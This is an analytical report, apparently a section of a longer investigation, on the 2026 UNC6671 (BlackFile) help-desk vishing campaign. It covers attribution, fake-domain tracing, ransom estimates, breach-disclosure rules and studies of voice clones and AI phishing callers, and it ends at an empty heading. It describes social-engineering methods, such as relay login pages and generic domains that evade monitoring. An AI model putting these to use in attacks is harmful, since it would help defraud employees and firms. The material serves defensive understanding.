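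The criminals have given their own accounts. Redact claimed in June that an "exiled affiliate" had hijacked the BlackFile name. Falcon admitted a connection with Redact but denied any with Helix or Pink, according to Paganini. They have obvious reasons to lie, but both statements would fit a group that had fallen out with some of its members.

Unit 42 tracks the four newer brands as separate clusters, meaning sets of attacks that look like the work of the same people. It also found a malicious browser extension and attributes it, with moderate confidence, to Helix's operators, so Helix may have its own developer. In November it named two more clusters, Vortex and Cinder, and IntelFusions notes that both overlap with UNC6671. Part of the disagreement may come from how finely each company sorts its cases. TechNadu's *Pink Extortion Group Linked to UNC6671 and The Com Uses Vishing* reports that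 Unit 42 published the Pink domains and Google attributed them to UNC6671.

Mitchell quotes two of Google's investigators, Tyler McLellan and Austin Larsen, who say the attackers get in the same way and have the same aims whether or not they are a single group. That is reasonable advice for a company trying to keep them out, but it is less helpful for working out who makes the calls. Google's statement about hired callers dates from May, when it was writing about BlackFile alone, and Pink or Helix could have arranged their calls differently. GuidePoint Security found Work Panel behind the summer's campaign, which makes that less likely, at least for the crews that used it.

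### ShinyHunters, UNC3753 and other callers

Security companies use different names for the gangs that pose as IT support, which makes it easy to count one gang twice or mistake two gangs for one.

| Google's label | Other names | What the callers want the employee to do | Relation to UNC6671 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6671 | BlackFile, Cordial Spider, O-UNC-045, CL-CRI-1116, PREY-0058 | Log in on a relay page | – |
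| UNC6661 | Snarky Spider, O-UNC-025 | Log in on a relay page | Separate, with very similar methods |
| UNC6240 | ShinyHunters, Bling Libra | Give up login details | Separate, though UNC6671 has borrowed its name |
| UNC3753 | Luna Moth, Chatty Spider, Silent Ransom Group | Share their screen | Separate, with different methods |

UNC6661 is the easiest to confuse with UNC6671. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a crew of native English speakers with ties to The Com. CrowdStrike's *Defending Against CORDIAL SPIDER and SNARKY SPIDER with Falcon Shield* treats the two as distinct despite "striking operational similarities". CyberScoop reports that CrowdStrike tells them apart by their working hours, the companies that supply their fake web addresses and the devices they register, among other things. CrowdStrike dates both groups' activity to October 2025 or earlier, while Google says UNC6671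 emerged in early 2026, so the two companies may define the group slightly differently.

Google treats UNC6671 and ShinyHunters as separate groups because they use different accounts to negotiate with victims, register their domains differently and run different leak sites. A gang could change any one of these on purpose, but the three together are decent evidence that the groups are separate. UNC6671 has signed at least one threat as ShinyHunters, presumably because victims had heard of the name, so the signature on a threat is poor evidence of who sent it.

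Alliances also change. In November, Okta linked a group of callers formerly associated with ShinyHunters to a new leak site called INCEPTION, though The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed who runs the site.

UNC3753 works differently from UNC6671. Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who investigated it for Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant, found that it targeted dozens of American law firms, financial firms and other professional businesses between January and May. It often begins with a harmless-looking email about an invoice. A caller posing as IT support then persuades the employee to share her screen and tries to install remote-control software, according to TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign*. People possibly connected with the group also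 tried to enter offices posing as IT technicians and copy files onto USB drives. McLellan worked on the Google report and both reports on UNC6671, so Google's separation of the two groups is unlikely to be an oversight.

### Did UNC6671 call the four hedge funds?

The closest thing to a direct link is a sentence in Paganini's article. After describing the campaign Google had uncovered, Paganini relays a Reuters report that Point72 had told investors it was a target and that, according to sources, "the hackers" had also tried to breach Two Sigma and Citadel. Reuters's sources may have known that the same people were responsible, but the reporters may equally have been referring to their own story from the day before, in which case "the hackers" means only whoever made the calls in that story. Paganini does not mention Millennium.

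The circumstantial evidence is stronger. GuidePoint Security found that the group shifted towards financial firms in July and targeted hedge funds heavily in August. The Financial Times reported that fake support staff asked for authenticator logins, which fits UNC6671 well and UNC3753 poorly.

But it would fit UNC6661 about as well, and Cinder and Vortex show how quickly new crews can adopt the same method. Paganini's list of imitated companies, which comes from a Reuters search, includes Bridgewater, another very large hedge fund manager, but none of the four. This is only weak evidence against the link, because Paganini names a small fraction of the companies and outside scans can miss a site that is online briefly. SiliconANGLE describes the hedge fund calls and Google's findings in the same article without stating that one group was behind both.

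UNC6671 is the most likely culprit, but nobody has publicly shown that it called any of the four funds, and different gangs may have called different funds. If UNC6671 did make the calls, the voices probably belonged to hired people pretending to be help desk staff, and Cohen's account of AI voice cloning is probably wrong. Google's findings are little help in working out how the callers sounded if they belonged to another gang. If any caller gave an employee a web address, the fund's security team could probably identify who was responsible by comparing it with the addresses Google published.

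## What the fake websites and ransom payments show about scale

The calls left no public record, but the fake websites used with them left traces in several databases that outsiders can search, and ransoms paid in Bitcoin also leave traces. These traces give a rough idea of the size of UNC6671's operation and some way to check whether AI has multiplied the number of companies that such a gang can attack.

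### How outsiders find a fake website

To put up a fake login page, a criminal first has to buy a domain, the main part of a web address, from a registrar, which publishes the date of the sale. The site also needs a certificate so that browsers can connect to it securely, and the organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs. GuidePoint Security found that the group typically had a certificate within hours of buying a domain.

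Neither record has to contain the name of the company under attack. UNC6671 at first bought a separate domain for each target, but Larsen and colleagues reported in May that it had switched to generic ones, such as createssopasskey[.]com. The attackers put each target's name and a dot in front of the domain. A domain's owner can add any number of names this way without telling the registrar, and a certificate can cover them all without listing them. cyberwarrior76 (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who reanalysed Google's list of domains, points out that companies often pay for services that watch new registrations for their name, and that these would have missed the fake sites.

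The names do appear in other records. Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Firms such as DomainTools collect these lookups from networks that share them, and the resulting history is called passive DNS. The service urlscan opens suspicious links and saves a copy of what it finds. A researcher who knows one of the gang's domains can search both services for the names that have appeared in front of that domain in web addresses.

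These searches miss some sites. An employee who opened a fake page on her own phone may have been using a network that shares no data, and urlscan may never have received the link. The searches can also produce false names, because some owners set up a domain to accept any name, which lets a stranger create a record for a company just by typing its name. According to cyberwarrior76, eight of the domains on Google's list still worked when Google published it, and seven of those did not accept arbitrary names, so somebody must have added each company to those seven on purpose. The same was probably true of the domains that had gone offline.

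### More than 200 companies

Google's list, published on 6 August, contained 72 domains and no victims' names. Reuters ran the domains through DomainTools and urlscan and found fake addresses for more than 200 companies, all built in the previous five weeks, according to Paganini. Many of the companies were large investment firms: Blackstone, KKR, Apollo, Bain Capital, TPG, Clearlake Capital and Bridgewater. Others included the futures exchange operator CME Group, the credit rating agency Moody's, and the law firms Paul Hastings and Greenberg Traurig. The attackers also targeted companies outside finance, including Uber, Zillow and Levi Strauss.

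At least one company on the list, Apollo, was breached. It disclosed on 21 August that attackers had got into some of its cloud platforms in early July (Kapko, 2026, *Apollo discloses data breach from ongoing wave of attacks hitting financial sector*). For most of the others, the fake address is the only public evidence of an attack. The number of companies that received calls could be well below 200. Google thought the attackers had probably used all 72 domains, but a domain with ten companies' names on it would count as used even if the callers had used only one of those names.

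GuidePoint Security arrived at a much smaller number, although it looked at a longer period.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Domains | April to early August | 72 |
| Reuters | Companies with a fake address | About five weeks to 6 August | More than 200 |
| GuidePoint Security | Organisations with a fake address | Late April to mid-August | At least 83 |

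GuidePoint found 104 company-specific addresses on 63 domains, but its count is not fully independent because it drew partly on Google's and Okta's published findings. Nobody has explained the gap between 83 and 200. DomainTools may see more lookups than GuidePoint's sources do, or GuidePoint may have left out abbreviations that it couldn't match to an organisation. The five-week period is also uncertain, because cyberwarrior76 describes the same Reuters list as four months of victims' names. If that is right, the attackers were preparing for about 12 new companies a week rather than 40.

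GuidePoint says 40% of the targets it lists were financial companies, but the counts in its table come to 30%, or 35% with insurers. Of the 83 targets, 25 were financial companies, made up of 12 investment managers, 8 private equity and venture capital firms and 5 others. Another 4 were insurers. The rest included 8 law firms, 7 transport companies and 6 construction and engineering firms.

The group focused more on finance towards the end, though the change was less steady than most accounts suggest. Google's list gives the industries that the group attacked with each domain. By cyberwarrior76's count, finance appears for 8 of the 17 domains from April, 1 of the 12 from May, 12 of the 22 from June, 12 of the 19 from July and both from August. The group seems to have mostly left financial firms alone in May and then returned to them.

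### How fast the group added domains

Google counted 28 new domains in April and May, or one every 2.2 days, and one every 1.6 days in June and July, according to SiliconANGLE. The pace increased by a little under 40%. cyberwarrior76 counted the entries in Google's table and got 29 for the first two months and 41 for the next two, or one every 1.5 days. The monthly figures show that the group bought fewer domains in July than in June, so the pace had stopped rising before the hedge fund calls became public. All of these counts are minimums, because Google's report mentions four more domains in its text that are missing from the table.

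The number of domains is a poor guide to the number of targets. The group used each of two domains from late June against companies in 11 industries, while a typical domain covered about two industries. The blogger thinks the attackers used these two to find out which companies were easy to fool, but concedes that a less disciplined member of the group may just have reused them more. The group also used some new domains against companies it had already targeted. GuidePoint Security found 12 organisations with fake addresses on two domains and 3 with addresses on three or more, perhaps because somebody had blocked the first site.

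The group bought 65 of the 72 domains between Monday and Friday and only one on a Sunday. cyberwarrior76 infers that a single organised team was buying them during office hours. A simpler explanation is that the group bought domains when it planned to call. It often used a site within minutes of buying the domain, and its callers posed as the help desk, whose calls would seem odd on a Sunday. Purchases would then cluster on weekdays regardless of how many teams were involved or whether the buying was automated.

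Publicity barely slowed the group down. GuidePoint found that the group bought another domain on 7 August, the day after Google published the list, and three more by 15 August. Live phishing sessions appeared on the new sites within about a day. A replacement domain costs tens of dollars at most, a tiny fraction of the ransoms.

### What the victims paid

Bitcoin's ledger publicly records every transfer but identifies the parties only by wallet address, so investigators have to learn from a victim or some other source which addresses belong to a gang. Google worked with ZachXBT, an independent researcher who traces cryptocurrency, and linked 18 addresses to BlackFile. Between 7 January and 12 May, those addresses received 141.65 bitcoin, worth about $10.69 million when the victims paid. The last of this money arrived a day after BlackFile announced it was closing.

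The group usually opened by demanding $1 million to $3 million, or slightly more, and often agreed to cut the amount by 50% to 75%. According to Google, as quoted by SecurityWeek, "In over 53% of tracked cases in this timeframe, final payments averaged $750,000." Other press accounts differ on the outcomes. SiliconANGLE wrote that roughly half of the negotiations ended near $750,000, while Paganini wrote that victims paid an average of about $750,000 in more than half of the cases.

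Paganini's version is closer to this. Payments can average $750,000 without any of them being near that amount, as with one payment of $300,000 and another of $1.2 million. But Google's sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that 53% of victims paid and that their payments averaged $750,000, or that payments averaged $750,000 in one group of cases and victims in the rest paid some other amount. The first reading seems a little more natural, since the percentage of cases that ended in payment is an obvious figure to report.

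On that reading, it is possible to estimate how many victims paid:

$10.69 million ÷ $750,000 ≈ 14 payments

Fourteen payments would be 53% of about 27 cases. On the other reading, there could have been many more payments, because the rest might have been small. Larsen and colleagues wrote in May that the group often lowered its demands to "low six-figure" amounts once a victim started negotiating, which seems lower than $750,000. If 53% of the payments averaged $750,000 and the others $200,000, the overall average would be about $490,000, and the same total would represent about 22 payments.

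The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. A victim might have paid in instalments, so 14 payments could have come from fewer than 14 companies. Google may also have missed some wallets, in which case more companies paid. As a rough check, if each of the 18 wallets had served one victim, the average payment would have been about $594,000, close to the average of about $600,000 that GuidePoint Security calculated for a later period. Somewhere between 14 and 22 payments seems reasonable.

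Using data from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, GuidePoint found payments of more than $8 million to 15 wallets between April and August. Google's total also covers April and early May, so the two may count some of the same payments. The group's known income for the year to mid-August was therefore between about $10.7 million, if the totals overlap completely, and about $19 million, if they don't overlap at all.

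The 14 payments and the 200 targets cover different companies, so dividing one by the other, which gives 7%, doesn't show what share of targeted companies paid. The victims who paid between January and May had mostly lost their data before the fake sites on Reuters's list existed, and many were probably manufacturers, property companies, hospitals or insurers, which SiliconANGLE lists as the group's earlier targets. No company that the group breached in July could have paid by 12 May. The payments should be compared with the number of companies targeted up to May, but Larsen and colleagues put that only at "dozens", which is too vague to give a useful rate. Fourteen payments would be about 47% of 30 targets but only 16% of 90.

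### Fifty targets or a thousand?

Vinod Paul, whose company sells cybersecurity to hedge funds, said in a Bloomberg article reprinted by Fortune that attackers who could once go after 50 organisations "can do 1,000" now. Paul gave no data, dates or definition of an attack. The company has a reason to stress the danger, but it also has a better view of attacks on hedge funds than most people do.

The figure of 1,000 is conceivable for a gang like UNC6671. Reuters found a pace of 200 companies in five weeks, at which the group would build fake sites for 1,000 companies in about six months. At GuidePoint's pace of 83 in four months, it would need four years. But Paul was talking about attacks, and both rates measure only preparation.

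The evidence for a twentyfold increase is much weaker. Google's "dozens" of targets in May were probably attacks it had learned about, while Reuters's 200 in August were web addresses, so the difference may not reflect rapid growth. Only the domain registrations come from the same source for the whole period, and they rose by about 40%. The number of targets could have grown faster, since the group may have put more companies on each domain. Paul may also have been comparing 2026 with several years earlier, which can't be checked with records that begin in April.

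Human callers seem able to go after more than fifty targets. *Special Alert*, by the security company Silent Push, describes an earlier "human-led" campaign against more than 100 large companies and attributes it to an alliance of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. Silent Push found the campaign through the attackers' fake websites, much as Reuters did.

A rough calculation suggests that UNC6671 would have needed only three or four callers to reach 200 companies in five weeks, or eight per working day. If the callers tried ten employees at each company and spent 15 minutes on each, including unanswered calls, the work would take 20 hours a day. Reaching 1,000 companies in the same five weeks would take about 17 callers. The ten employees and the 15 minutes are guesses, but if both were twice as high, the larger campaign would still need only about 70 callers, fewer people than many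 call centres employ.

The gangs appear able to find such people. Push Security's researchers got inside a related phishing console and watched victims' details arrive. They also saw the console's developer recruiting callers on Telegram with promises of six or seven figures a week, which are surely exaggerated. According to cyberwarrior76, the console's operator has to let each victim onto the fake page and type her password into the real site by hand. A successful call therefore occupies two people for several minutes, and a gang that wants to make more calls at once has to hire operators as well as callers.

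Reusable templates save more labour than this takes. Work Panel, the console that at least one of UNC6671's crews used, can build a fake Microsoft login page from a single email address at the target company, because Microsoft's systems supply that company's logo, colours and welcome text to anyone who requests them. A new site is ready within minutes. Diallo also describes phishing emails with blanks that the console fills in with the company's name and branding. Criminals could have programmed all of these features ten years ago.

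Security researcher Jeremiah Fowler, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said criminals can now assemble a profile of a victim in minutes, which once took a skilled person weeks. AI could help with that, but Work Panel's callers already have a commercial contact database, and a help desk call doesn't require much more information.

UNC6671 could therefore have reached 200 companies, and probably 1,000, without using AI on the calls. AI callers would help more if a gang wanted to ring thousands of small businesses, because each success would bring in too little money to attract human callers working on commission. GuidePoint Security found that UNC6671 instead deliberately chose large organisations that could pay.

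## Confirmed breaches and what firms must disclose

The ransom payments show that companies lost data to UNC6671, but not which ones. CyberScoop's *Details emerge on BlackFile’s recent attacks on financial companies* reports that more than two dozen organisations breached by the group called in Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, between January and August 2026. Some were financial firms that called in August. The article names none of them, and other victims presumably hired other investigators or nobody. The clearest public case in finance is Apollo Global Management, a New York private equity firm with about $1 trillion in assets. CyberScoop calls it the campaign's first victim to formally disclose a compromise of sensitive personal data.

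### Apollo's breach

Apollo filed its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the affected people dated 21 August, with California's attorney general. The letter describes a "social engineering incident", meaning that somebody deceived Apollo's staff. Intruders had access to "certain cloud platforms" between 6 and 10 July. On 12 August, Apollo learned that the information "potentially impacted" included names, dates of birth, home addresses, contact details and Social Security numbers. The dates and types of data match Goodwin's description of the unnamed asset manager, so that firm is almost certainly Apollo.

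Goodwin wrote that the attackers stole this information, and so did Reuters, in a story that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Apollo Global Reveals Data Breach After Hackers Target Financial Firms* (2026). Apollo's phrase "potentially impacted" is slightly weaker, since it could describe files that the intruders could have opened but didn't. If UNC6671 was responsible, the attackers probably did steal the files, because the group usually copies files in bulk.

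Apollo has not said how many people the breach affected. Emery Reddy, a plaintiffs' law firm, puts the number at 500 or more in California alone. The firm probably inferred this from California law, which requires a company to file a sample letter when it notifies more than 500 residents. The inference is reasonable, though a company could also file a letter voluntarily.

It is also unclear who these people are. Apollo's head of human capital signed the letter, which suggests they are employees. But Apollo has only about 5,000 employees worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Apollo blames social engineering for a four-day breach in July*, and it seems unlikely that a tenth of them live in California. Former employees, investors or staff at companies Apollo owns may be among those affected.

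A company's silence is weak evidence that it was not breached. SiliconANGLE reported on 6 August that none of the companies with fake addresses had confirmed a breach, but the intruders' access to Apollo's systems had ended almost four weeks earlier. Apollo has never said when it detected the intruders, so it may not have known about them by 6 August.

### Who was behind it?

Apollo did not name an attacker or mention a phone call. Its only reference to a wider campaign is the phrase "Similar to other financial services firms". Journalists connected the attack to UNC6671. Kapko pointed to Google's attribution of the campaign, and Reuters placed Apollo among the dozens of firms the callers had targeted. The Next Web noted that no group had claimed the attack.

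Fairly good circumstantial evidence links the Apollo breach to UNC6671. Reuters had found a fake address for Apollo on one of the domains Google attributes to the group. It dated the fake addresses to the five weeks before 6 August, so the earliest appeared around 2 July, just before the intruders got in. Flashpoint, a security company, told CyberScoop that it had also seen malicious websites aimed at Apollo, though these may have been the same ones. The intruders broke into cloud platforms, which also fits the method Larsen and colleagues described.

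UNC6661 uses much the same methods, but UNC6671 is the more likely culprit because a fake address was on its domains. Only Apollo's investigators could confirm this, for example by finding the fake page in an employee's browser history. None of the evidence shows how the caller sounded.

### Other victims and other gangs

Two companies outside finance may also be victims of the campaign. Uber Freight and Levi Strauss both said in August that they were investigating unauthorised access to their systems, according to Insurance Journal. Reuters had found fake addresses for Levi Strauss and for Uber, Uber Freight's parent. Levi Strauss said the attackers had compromised three employees' work computers and taken corporate data. Its breach fits UNC6671 slightly less well than Apollo's does, because the group normally steals a login and doesn't need the employee's computer. UNC3753, the gang that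 persuades employees to share their screens, could also be responsible.

The Next Web also mentions RingCentral, a business phone company that lost 1.6 million records after a phone call. Attackers use phone calls too often for that alone to link the breach to UNC6671.

Breaches at wealth managers, which invest money for individuals and families, are even easier to confuse with the campaign. Cohen's article on the hedge fund calls ends with a list of eleven wealth managers that attackers hit or targeted in 2026. He linked the Mercer breach to ShinyHunters, which Google treats as a separate group.

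Two other breaches on his list began in 2025. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that an intruder had access to one Cetera employee's email account from 7 July to 21 August 2025, which is probably too early for UNC6671. InvestmentNews' *Mariner discloses cloud breach impacting nearly 9,000 individuals* (2026) describes a break-in at Mariner that November through cloud applications used by three employees. Google dates UNC6671 to early 2026, which would rule out the group's involvement, but CrowdStrike traces the same group to October 2025 or earlier. The dates alone therefore don't rule out a link to the Mariner breach, though there is no positive evidence for one.

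Cetera's breach became public in March 2026 and Mariner's in June, each about seven months after the intrusion. At that pace, a hedge fund that lost personal data in August 2026 would disclose it around March 2027, so the apparent lack of such a filing by early December is only weak evidence that no fund lost data.

### Leaks, lawsuits and arrests

Apollo's data had not appeared on any leak site when The Next Web published its article, and Apollo said it had no evidence that anyone had posted the data or used it for fraud. This does little to show that the data is safe, because UNC6671 had published only samples and file lists as of May, and it is supposed not to publish data from victims that pay. An Apollo spokesperson did not answer when TechCrunch asked whether the firm had paid.

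Apollo shareholders have filed two proposed class actions in federal court in New York, accusing the firm of failing to protect customers' personal information, according to Law360's *Apollo Shareholders Say Their Data Was Exposed To Hackers*. Lawsuits like these often follow within days of a breach notice and rely mostly on its contents, so they add little evidence at first. They could add more if a judge orders Apollo to hand over its investigators' findings, but companies often settle before that. *Vishing* (Alvarez, Jehl and colleagues, 2026) also advises firms to involve outside lawyers from the start so that investigators' work stays privileged, or protected from disclosure in court.

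No one linked to UNC6671 appears to have been publicly arrested by early December 2026. The best-known arrest for this kind of crime involved Scattered Spider. Fortune (2025) reported that American prosecutors had accused a teenager named Jubair of helping to trick help desks into resetting passwords, in a scheme with 47 American victims. Three were financial services firms, but the complaint did not name any of the 47, so the public may not learn whose systems the criminals entered even when there is a prosecution.

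Arresting UNC6671's callers might not slow the group much. CyberScoop reports that it uses hundreds of them, often low-level recruits who work for a small fee or to earn goodwill, while Google's Austin Larsen estimates that fewer than a dozen people run the operation. The fake websites would have required far fewer callers, so many probably work only occasionally. The large number of callers is also further evidence that people make most of the calls.

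### Why a hedge fund's breach may stay secret

American disclosure rules mostly protect individuals whose personal data a company holds. A hedge fund's positions and trading models are not personal data, and its largest investors are often institutions. An intruder could steal a great deal from a fund without triggering a public notice.

| Rule | Does it apply to a privately owned hedge fund manager? | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
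|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Yes, generally in each state where affected people live | Someone obtains personal data, such as a name with a Social Security number | The affected people and often a state office, which may publish it |
| SEC Regulation S-P | Yes, if the manager is registered with the SEC | Someone has accessed or used sensitive customer information, or probably has | The affected people |
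| New York's 72-hour rule | Usually not | A serious incident at a firm that the state's financial regulator licenses | The regulator |
| SEC Form PF | Yes, for large managers | A serious disruption of a fund's critical operations | The SEC, in confidence |
| SEC rule for listed companies | No | An incident that matters to the company's shareholders | Everyone |

Most of the public record comes from disclosures required by state law, and states publish different details. California posted Apollo's letter, which does not give the total number of people affected. Companies that report a breach to Maine must state how many people were affected everywhere. An entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* shows that Consero Global Solutions, a financial services company, reported 9,268 people affected, only 20 of them in Maine. A breach that affects even one person in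 Maine can therefore make public a national total that the company left out of its letters.

These registers cover breaches of personal data, and even very small ones can appear. Massachusetts OCA's *2026 Data Breach Notification Report* (2026), from the state's consumer affairs office, includes a law firm's breach that affected one resident. It would not include the theft of a hedge fund's entire library of trading models if no personal data was taken.

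Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule for brokers, registered advisers and some other financial firms, gives a firm 30 days to notify affected people after it becomes aware of unauthorized access to customer information. Goodwin notes that the latest version now applies to both large and small firms. The rule covers only customers who are individuals, so it can protect a wealthy person who invests in a fund but not a pension fund that does. A firm can skip the notice if it investigates and concludes that the information is unlikely to be used in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience. The notice goes to customers, not the SEC. In 2022, the SEC proposed requiring advisers to report significant cyber incidents to it within 48 hours, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

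Whether Apollo's letters met the 30-day deadline depends on when the 30 days began. Apollo sent them nine days after it learned what data was involved, but 42 days after the intruders' access ended. If the 30 days began when Apollo first had reason to think that customers' data was exposed, and that was before 22 July, the letters were late. If the affected people were all employees, only state law applied to them, not Regulation S-P.

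New York's 72-hour reporting rule covers banks, insurers and other companies that hold a licence from the state's Department of Financial Services. A hedge fund manager doesn't normally need one, even if its office is in Manhattan, though a bank or insurer in the same corporate group might. The department generally keeps these reports confidential.

Managers of private funds use Form PF to report their funds' size, borrowing and risks to the SEC, and federal law keeps the filings mostly secret. Under changes the SEC adopted in 2023, large hedge fund managers must also report certain emergencies within 72 hours, including a significant disruption of a fund's critical operations. Ransomware that stopped a fund from trading would probably qualify, but extortion over stolen data usually wouldn't, because the fund's systems keep running.

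Listed companies must publicly report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable shareholder. Apollo, Blackstone and KKR are listed, but Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma are privately owned. Private equity firms may therefore look more vulnerable than hedge funds partly because more of them have to report.

Paying a ransom does not cancel a duty to notify people, but it can keep a breach hidden if no such duty exists. For example, a fund that lost only trading models could pay the extortionists, and none of these rules would require it to tell the public.

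### A stolen code but no personal data

Suppose an analyst at a large, privately owned hedge fund manager in New York gives her password and a login code to a caller posing as help desk staff. The intruder spends forty minutes in her account and opens two research notes and a list of the fund's positions. The security team then notices a new device on the account and cuts off the session, and trading continues as normal.

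The manager would probably not have to report this to any regulator. The intruder obtained no personal data, so state breach laws and Regulation S-P require no notices. Form PF requires no emergency report because nothing disrupted the fund's operations. New York's reporting rules for licensed firms don't apply because the manager has no licence there. The manager should still keep a written record of its investigation and its reasons for not notifying anyone, which SEC examiners could later ask to see.

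A fund manager's duty to tell investors about a breach depends mainly on its contracts with them. Large investors often negotiate side letters, private agreements that add to a fund's standard terms, and some of these require notice of a security incident even if no personal data is involved. Alvarez and colleagues therefore list contractual notices separately from regulatory ones, and they add that a cyber insurer may have its own notice requirements. The manager also can't mislead investors, so if a pension fund later asks whether anyone has entered the manager's systems, the manager can't answer no. A side letter that requires notice could also explain Point72's message to its investors.

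The manager would not have to tell the public anything, so an outsider could not tell the fund apart from one whose analyst had hung up on the caller. A near miss like this would support the claim that the August attackers came close, but the disclosure rules are almost useless for finding one.

The hard part for the manager is proving that the intruder saw no personal data. The analyst's mailbox might contain an investor's tax form or a colleague's passport scan, and reading an email may leave less of a trace than downloading a file. Under Regulation S-P, a firm that can't work out whose information an intruder reached generally has to notify everyone whose sensitive information was on the affected system. Goodwin therefore advises firms to check in advance that their cloud and login records are detailed enough to show what an intruder accessed.

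If the intruder had also copied one form with the name and Social Security number of an investor in Massachusetts, the manager would have to notify her and the state. The breach would appear in the register of the Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation, which lists the company, the number of residents affected and the types of data. The register does not record how the intruder got in, so a reader could not tell that the breach began with a phone call or whether the caller used a cloned voice.

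## Experiments with cloned voices and AI callers

Breach filings don't record how a caller sounded, but experiments can show how much difference a cloned voice would have made. Two weeks after the first reports of the hedge fund calls, JPMorganChase wrote that AI was making attacks like these "more persuasive and easier to scale". The first claim is mostly about voice clones and the second about AI callers. Researchers have tested both, though not under the conditions of a working morning at a hedge fund.

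### Does a clone sound like the person?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial tool from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans. Without mentioning AI, they played pairs of clips, averaging about five seconds each, to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time.

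*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and clips of about 12 seconds. It used a different company's software, and only 59% of responses accepted the clone as the real speaker. Listeners also struggled with genuine recordings, so the lower rate may not mean that these clones were less convincing.

| What the listener compared | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all responses) |
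|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

A fairer comparison asks how far the clone gets from the similar stranger towards the real person:

Barrington and colleagues: (83 − 11) ÷ (100 − 11) ≈ 81%

Tang and Groh: (59 − 26) ÷ (69 − 26) ≈ 77%

On this measure the two studies nearly agree, though partly by luck, because one uses medians and the other averages, and the two teams chose their similar strangers differently. The lower headline figure from 2026 mostly reflects how hard it is to match unfamiliar voices across different recordings, so it is not evidence that clones are poor.

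Some voices also copy much better than others. In Tang and Groh's test, most listeners rejected the clone for 26% of the pairs and split evenly on another 16%. A careful attacker can listen to a clone before using it and would presumably discard a bad one, so the average may understate the danger.

Neither study tested listeners on the voices of people they worked with. Barrington and colleagues used speakers the listeners had no reason to know. Tang and Groh's listeners could pick the speaker's name from a short list in only 22% of trials, and some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people match recordings more accurately when the voice is familiar. An assistant who has worked for the same portfolio manager for years might therefore notice an odd speech rhythm that a stranger would miss, but she might also ignore it if she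 already believed she knew who was calling.

Other differences probably favour the attacker. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, whereas people on real calls may pay less attention to it and be easier to fool. Listeners in both studies also heard recordings that weren't played over a phone line. A phone line removes some of the detail in a voice and can hide small faults.

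### Can listeners hear that a voice is artificial?

A clone can sound human without sounding much like its target, so researchers test the two qualities separately. Barrington and colleagues told a second group, of 300 listeners, that some of the voices were AI-generated and played them both real and cloned voices. These listeners identified 61% of the clones as artificial and 67% of the real voices as real, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

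Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments, each with 50 British listeners. The experiments compared real voices with clones made from about four minutes of each person's speech, and with generic AI voices that weren't modelled on a specific person.

| Experiment | Type of AI voice | AI voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
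|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clone | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | Clone | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | Generic | 41% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, both types together | Clone | 70% | 72% |
| Lavan and colleagues, both types together | Generic | 39% | 72% |

Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could hardly tell the cloned voices from real ones, but they did fairly well with the generic voices. The test was hard because each clip was a single sentence and the researchers had removed breaths and background noise, which can be clues, from both the real and artificial voices.

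A real call would give the listener more evidence than a short, scripted clip. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, although the researchers could not separate the effect of the script from the effect of length. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, but their clips were recordings, so the study did not test whether this works on an AI caller that can reply.

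The results for generic voices are more relevant to calls from a fake help desk. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate each voice out of 100 before mentioning AI. The generic voices scored 58 for dominance, against 40 for the human ones, and 58 for trustworthiness, against 54. Both qualities would help a caller who is telling an employee to update her login settings. A generic voice might still fool an unsuspecting employee, even if a suspicious listener could identify it as artificial.

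*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested generic voices on actual scam scripts. Twenty-two Americans heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the opening of a bank, tax or prize scam, and correctly classified only 37.5% as AI or human. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but they also let listeners answer "unsure" and counted that as wrong, and random choice among three answers would score 33%. The experiment shows that these listeners couldn't tell these voices apart, but it used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so it doesn't establish much about other voices.

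The largest recent study suggests that people have become suspicious of callers in general. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults about scam calls in human and AI voices. The team's own summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that participants identified AI voices correctly 70% of the time but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They called most voices artificial, and the average of the two rates is 47% to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

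Participants who often used AI were no better at spotting AI voices than those who never used it, so a hedge fund's analysts would probably have no advantage. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that unaided listening is not enough to detect such voices reliably in realistic conditions. It also describes an experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped people only slightly.

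### An AI caller that asks for a password

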